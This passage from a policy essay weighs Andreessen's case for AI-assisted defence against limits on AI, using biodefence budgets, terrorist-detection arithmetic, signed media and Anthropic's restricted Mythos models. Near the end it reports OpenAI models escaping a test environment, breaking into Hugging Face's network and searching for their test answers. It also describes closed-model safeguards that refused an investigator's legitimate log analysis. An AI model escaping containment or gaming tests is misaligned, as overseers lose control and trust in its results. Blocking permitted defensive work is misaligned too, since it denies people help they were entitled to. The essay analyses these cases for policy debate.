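| BARDA, which develops vaccines, drugs and tests | $1,015m | $1,050m | $654m |
| Project BioShield, which buys finished ones | $825m | $850m | $725m |
| National stockpile of medical supplies | $980m | $1,000m | – |
| Pandemic influenza | $315m | $308m | – |

The four programmes together grew by 2.3% from 2025 to 2026. For 2027 the White House proposed cutting BARDA by more than a third and ending the Medical Reserve Corps, which has more than 260,000 emergency volunteers.

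Congress often refuses such cuts. The administration proposed $4.3 billion for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2026, and Congress provided $9.1 billion, according to ASPPH, an association of public health schools. In *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026), AABB judged that Congress was also unlikely to adopt the 2027 proposal unchanged. A House committee has since approved a bill that would raise ASPR's funding, according to Sureka's *House Appropriations Committee advances FY27 labor, health and education spending bill*.

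So funding is holding steady, which is far from the major effort Andreessen asked for. Federal health agencies estimated in 2026 that BARDA needs $33.2 billion over three years, compared with $5.3 billion if funding stays level, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*. Agencies have an obvious reason to ask for more, and the estimate seems to cover more than BARDA's line in the table. Still, the sum is affordable by the AI industry's standards. Bengio and colleagues cite a figure of $33.9 billion for private investment in generative AI in 2024 alone.

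Governments spend more on defence after an attack. When someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, US biodefence spending rose from roughly $700 million to about $4 billion in a year. But much of that money went on anthrax. Congressional investigators found in 2021 that nearly half of the national stockpile's budget had gone on a single anthrax vaccine for a decade, and that vaccine would be little use against a new virus.

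Andreessen made his forecast conditional on a large effort, so these budgets don't refute it. They show that the largest American programmes have not yet met that condition, while AI has kept improving.

### Looking for terrorists

"Hunting terrorists" could mean searching a whole population for plotters nobody suspects, or learning more about people already under suspicion. The first is much harder because terrorists are so rare.

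If a country of 100 million people had 1,000 plotters, a program that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. About 1 flag in 100 would be right. Catching the other ten plotters would barely change that. For half of the flags to be right, the program could wrongly flag only about 1 innocent person in 100,000, a hundredth of the original rate.

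A list on which 1 person in 100 is a plotter might still be worth having, since the rate in the whole population is 1 in 100,000. If each name took ten hours to check, about 560 investigators could finish the list in a year. A large country could afford that, but 100,000 innocent people would be investigated each time the program was run.

The bigger difficulty is building a program that accurate. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, point out that banks can learn to spot card fraud from thousands of known cases a year. Terrorist attacks are few, and each is planned differently, so a program has very little to learn from. They give the example of Hank Asher, the owner of a data company, who searched American records for likely terrorists just after the attacks of 11 September 2001. His list of 1,200 people included only five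 of the 19 hijackers, so more than 99% of the names were wrong, even though he already knew who had carried out the attacks and how.

Jonas and Harper would rather have investigators follow known leads. Before the attacks, US authorities suspected two of the future hijackers and knew they were in the country. One was listed in the San Diego telephone directory under his own name. The hijackers shared addresses, telephone numbers and a credit card, so finding one could have led to others. But the FBI assigned the search for one of the two to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

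Taipale (2007) disputed Jonas and Harper's argument in testimony to the US Senate, defending the need for predictive tools and proposing ways to build privacy protections into them. A National Research Council committee took a view closer to Jonas and Harper's. It concluded that automatically identifying terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" (quoted by Smart Data Collective).

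These arguments long predate modern language models, which weaken part of the case. A model can recognise a bomb plot in a written message without having seen thousands of earlier plots. It can also help investigators follow leads, for instance by translating documents or matching different spellings of a name. But the arithmetic of false alarms hasn't changed, and a lone attacker who gets advice from an AI instead of accomplices leaves fewer connections for investigators to follow. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) expects AI to improve detection and crisis response, but also to enable more sophisticated weapons for states and other groups.

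Searching everyone also conflicts with Andreessen's own politics. In his essay on a16z's website, he rejects "monitoring and controlling all computers" as totalitarian and condemns China for using AI to control its population. A program that looks for unknown plotters in everyone's messages, travel and purchases would need much of the same monitoring. Following leads about named suspects avoids most of this conflict, and AI is likely to be most useful there. Andreessen doesn't say which approach he means.

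### Signed media

Andreessen proposes cryptographic signatures as a defence against faked videos. To sign a video, a program reduces the file to a short code called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even a single pixel. The program then uses the publisher's secret key to turn the hash into a signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows the file's origin, but not that the scene is real, because a publisher can knowingly sign a fake video, or a camera can record one playing on a screen.

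Viewers can infer little from a missing signature while most honest people don't sign their files. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 videos are fake and none of the fakes carries a trusted signature. If publishers sign 10% of the genuine videos, 905 videos remain unsigned and 5.5% of those are fake, barely more than the 5% among all the videos. If publishers sign 99% of the genuine videos, about 60 videos remain unsigned and more than 80% of those are fake. The protection from signing, like that from software patches, depends on how many people adopt it. Near-universal signing would also make life harder for people who film soldiers or police and need to stay anonymous.

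Websites have to cooperate too. A social network that compresses a video changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches. The network would have to check the signature before compressing the video, then attach a new one and show viewers the result. A screenshot doesn't keep the signature. Bengio and colleagues include labels for AI-made content among the possible defences, but they find little concrete evidence about how well most such measures work. The alternative for unsigned files is software that detects AI-generated content, which they describe as still "nascent".

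Signatures work best where the recipient can insist on them. A company can refuse to pay any invoice that its supplier hasn't signed, however convincing the accompanying video call. A grandmother who hears her grandson's cloned voice on the telephone has no such rule. A missing signature also doesn't help a woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake, because the people sharing it may already know it is fake.

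## Whether defence can replace limits on AI

Even imperfect defences might be the best answer to misuse if every limit on AI were unenforceable or did more harm than it prevented. Andreessen makes that case only against a total ban. Since 2023, companies and governments have tried or proposed narrower limits, which are a harder test for his argument.

### Keeping a model back

Andreessen says that nobody can contain "math and code", but training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, also takes a huge number of advanced chips. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes that computing power is the only thing governments can realistically regulate, because chips are scarce and traceable, while anyone can copy software for almost nothing.

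Amodei supports chip controls in his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, but he describes smuggling as rampant. Chinese companies also need fewer chips because they use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Amodei thinks this can bring them within a few months of the best American models.

A developer can also limit a finished model by keeping it on its own servers. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it would not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40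 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations to join.

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, went to an older and weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cybersecurity restrictions, and only approved defenders could use it. The public therefore got most of the model's abilities two months after the first defenders, except those that had worried Anthropic. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the restrictions and found none, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one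 in a short trial.

Days later the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took both versions offline. They came back after about two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Nobody had to seize any GPUs to enforce the controls. But the defenders lost Mythos 5 as well, and any hospital or bank that relies on a model it doesn't control runs this risk.

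When Anthropic announced Mythos, it wrote that "the same capabilities that make AI models dangerous in the wrong hands" are also extremely useful for repairing software. This is almost word for word Andreessen's third premise. Anthropic accepted the premise but still withheld the model so that defenders could use those capabilities first. A person can therefore believe in AI-assisted defence and still support limits.

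### How long the head start lasts

Andreessen's first premise looks stronger over a longer period. In early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and in October the gap in cybersecurity skills was six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. It estimates that the gap has shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

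If Epoch AI's figure applies to Mythos Preview, attackers could download a model about as capable by November 2026. Many defenders need longer than that to patch their systems. American hospitals take 491 days on average to apply critical security updates to their equipment, according to *Operation Patchlight* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. That is about 16 months, more than twice the defenders' head start.

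Repairs can also help attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, which used them to identify the flaws and produce working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. As a model's early users repair more flaws, their published fixes may give attackers more clues.

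In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, said that releasing Mythos to everyone at once would clearly have favoured attackers. Michael Sulmeyer, who was responsible for cyber policy at the Pentagon, could not think of a better approach than Glasswing, but doubted that society would manage the transition.

Mishcon de Reya agrees with Andreessen about the long run. The firm thinks closed models delay the outcome without changing it, and recommends building systems that stay secure even when the attacker has the same tools. Cryptographers already work this way, since they assume that an enemy knows the algorithm. This is good advice for new software, but a hospital still has to protect its old machines in the meantime. And if Amodei is right that defence against a pandemic weapon takes years, biology may have no equivalent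 of secure software.

### The price of watching everyone

Andreessen also objects that containing AI would require so much surveillance that we "would not have a society left to protect". In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also weighed the harms of surveillance against the protection it could offer, but he was less sure that the harms were greater.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world in which anybody could make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Among billions of people, a few would do it, and arresting them afterwards would not undo the destruction. He argues that such a world might survive only with extremely effective preventive policing, perhaps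 by monitoring everyone all the time. Bostrom doesn't recommend building that system now, and he warns that it could help a tyrant keep power. But he thinks it might be justified if the alternative were the end of civilisation.

Stopping 99% of attempts would be a good result against bank fraud, but it is not enough when a single success would be a disaster. If one person in ten million wanted to cause such a disaster and had the means, there would be 800 of them in the world. Defenders who had a 99% chance of stopping each one would still let about eight through, and would have roughly a 1 in 3,000 chance of stopping them all. To have an even chance of stopping everyone, they would need a success rate above 99.9%.

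Nobody has shown that AI puts such a weapon within everyone's reach, and laboratory trials so far have had mixed results. Bostrom's argument is about what would follow if AI did. Andreessen can fairly reply that a permanent police state is also a catastrophe, and perhaps a more likely one.

But his fear of surveillance is also a reason to accept some limits early. While a dangerous model exists only on its developer's servers, a government can prevent misuse by watching that developer. Once anyone can download the model, the government would have to watch everyone with a powerful enough computer. Restricting a few companies may be the best way to avoid the surveillance he fears.

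### What limits cost defenders

The best evidence that limits can hurt defenders comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 it found that an AI agent system had broken into part of its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier version of the model in the Firefox experiment, on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending any of the stolen passwords in the log outside the company.

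The closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026). The safeguards that had made Fable safe enough for the public therefore hindered the people it was supposed to help. Hugging Face says that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to have a suitable model ready before an attack, which they can do only if somebody has released one.

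David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, went further that month. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that American companies have no reason to limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. Under this rule, the least cautious developer in the world would set the standard for all the others. The rule also doesn't account for attackers who would use the stronger American models, just as the person behind the PaperCut campaign used an open-weight model.

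A better remedy is to vary the limits by user. In October 2026 Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer restrictions for those who qualify. Mishcon de Reya also favours tiered access, because lawyers and security testers have legitimate work that ordinary safeguards block. But users have to apply and qualify, ideally before an attack, and a school without security staff probably won't.

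On 24 July a16z, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Meta and 21 other organisations signed an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), while the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open-weight models. The signatories concede that nobody can recall a released model and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models with "comparable capabilities". They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, as the two weeks without Mythos 5 showed. OpenAI and Google signed soon afterwards but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

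The letter, like Andreessen's essay, is mainly an argument against prohibition. Amodei replied three days later that he had never asked for one. Barring American businesses from Chinese models would not stop criminals, he wrote, because criminals are unlikely to be "legitimate US businesses". He proposed three other measures in his statement for Anthropic:

- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China;
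- acting against distillation on an industrial scale;
- requiring safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with weaker models exempt.

The third measure bears most directly on misuse, since the tests would show whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. By contrast, the White House's voluntary reviews covered only closed models that summer, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But a test prevents harm only if a developer is forbidden to release a model that fails. That would amount to a ban on any open-weight model without reliable safeguards, though not on all open-weight models. Amodei also admits that testing would have to be global, including China. He thinks China might agree to tests for biological weapons out of self-interest.

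Both sides agree that open models are valuable and that a general ban would be a mistake. They disagree about who should have the burden of proof when the risks of a powerful new model are uncertain. The signatories warn against "premature restrictions", while Amodei wants developers to produce the evidence before release. Amodei's approach makes more sense for models that nobody can recall, because their release is permanent, whereas a government can later lift a mistaken restriction.

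### Favouring defence on purpose

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a middle position in *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He shares Andreessen's view that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he argues that people should choose which technologies to speed up, because profit-seeking alone will not lead people to the right ones. He calls this defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, and his examples include cleaner indoor air, vaccines, secure hardware and cryptography.

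Operation Patchlight is a costed plan in the same spirit, although it covers only software. Its premise is that AI could greatly improve security, but that this outcome is "not guaranteed". An attacker can make millions from one flaw in a free program, while the benefit of fixing it is spread over so many users that none has much reason to pay. IFP therefore proposed spending $2.4 billion over three years, with $1.4 billion for securing open-source code and $1 billion for tools for defenders of critical infrastructure. AI companies would also give defenders early access to new models. For comparison, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, but only $4 million in cash for open-source security groups. Free use of a model helps people find flaws, but maintainers still need paid time to check the repairs.

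Buterin's approach works well for an air filter, which doesn't help attackers. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model, because attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws, as Neuberger points out in a16z's *Cyber Resilience in an AI World*. A model that finds flaws faster speeds up both sides. To favour defenders, somebody has to decide who gets the model first or who may use it without safeguards, and either decision is a limit on AI. Buterin went further in January 2025, writing that if making people liable for the harm their AI does proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

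### Whom the law deters

Andreessen's second premise, that existing law covers the harm, depends on attackers fearing punishment and the police being able to find them. Ransomware gangs fear prison but often live where the police can't reach them. Neuberger told a16z that some countries shelter the gangs, while others shelter the cryptocurrency services that handle the ransoms. She added that attackers can now set up and dismantle their equipment faster, which makes evidence harder to find, while the laws for investigating them have hardly changed. Jai Ramaswamy, her colleague and a former cybercrime prosecutor, said that a request for evidence from another country can take months or years.

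A severe penalty cannot make up for a low chance of conviction. A ten-year sentence with a 1 in 200 chance of conviction works out at an average of about 18 days in prison per crime. If AI lets one person attack hundreds of organisations in a day and then delete the traces, the expected punishment for each attack is even smaller.

Ramaswamy also gave an example of law that hinders defence. American banks have adopted AI much faster to detect fraud than to detect money laundering, largely because the rules on money laundering require them to validate each new model, which can take months. This supports Andreessen's general distrust of regulation. But fixing the problem means changing the rules, which requires new legislation or at least new regulation.

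In his 2023 essay Andreessen wrote "We don't even need new laws", but his firm, a16z, now makes nine groups of proposals to Congress in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. Many fit the essay, such as applying existing criminal law to people who use AI, or having the Justice Department look for gaps in that law. Others are about the models themselves. Developers of the more powerful models would have to publish basic facts about them, and a federal office would test what AI can contribute to chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. The firm does not ask for the government to have the power to stop a release if those tests go badly.

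The roadmap also has the boldest version of the third premise. There a16z writes that AI "does not create net-new incremental risk" because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. Yet in the same passage a16z warns that AI could allow many more groups to attack critical infrastructure. AI's help to attackers and defenders cancels out only if both can use it equally well, and the hospitals with their 491-day delay can't.

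The case for a new law is clearer in biology. Making a bioweapon is already a crime, but that law targets the maker, and a company that unknowingly sells him the DNA may have broken no rule. In June 2026 the heads of AI companies called for mandatory screening of DNA orders. Such a law would work before an attack and would not depend on deterring terrorists. It would also put no limit on AI, which supports Andreessen's view that governments can reduce misuse without restricting the technology, but the need for it contradicts his claim that existing law is enough.

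### Whether the defender's AI obeys

All of this assumes that a defender's AI does what it is told. In the essay on a16z's website, Andreessen dismisses the fear of uncontrolled AI by saying that people build, own and control AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023) that this control is in doubt and that Andreessen had assumed it without argument. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the intruders at Hugging Face were its own models, which had escaped from a test environment to look for the answers to their tests.

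Defence makes this problem more pressing because defenders have to give AI more power if they want it to act quickly. Neuberger wants AI to shut down a suspicious account immediately, before any investigation. Sam Jones, whose company Method Security builds AI systems for attack and defence, told a16z that nobody should trust AI straight off the shelf, since even a low error rate adds up over many decisions. At one mistake per 1,000 decisions, a system that made 100,000 decisions a day would get 100 of them wrong, and in a hospital some of those mistakes could lock a doctor out of a patient's records.

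Jones surrounds the model with ordinary software that restricts what it can do. A large company can pay for that and test the result, but a small hospital has to rely on whoever sold it the system. The mandatory tests that Amodei proposes would also look for models that disobey, so they could protect defenders who buy AI, such as the hospital, as well as the victims of people who misuse it.
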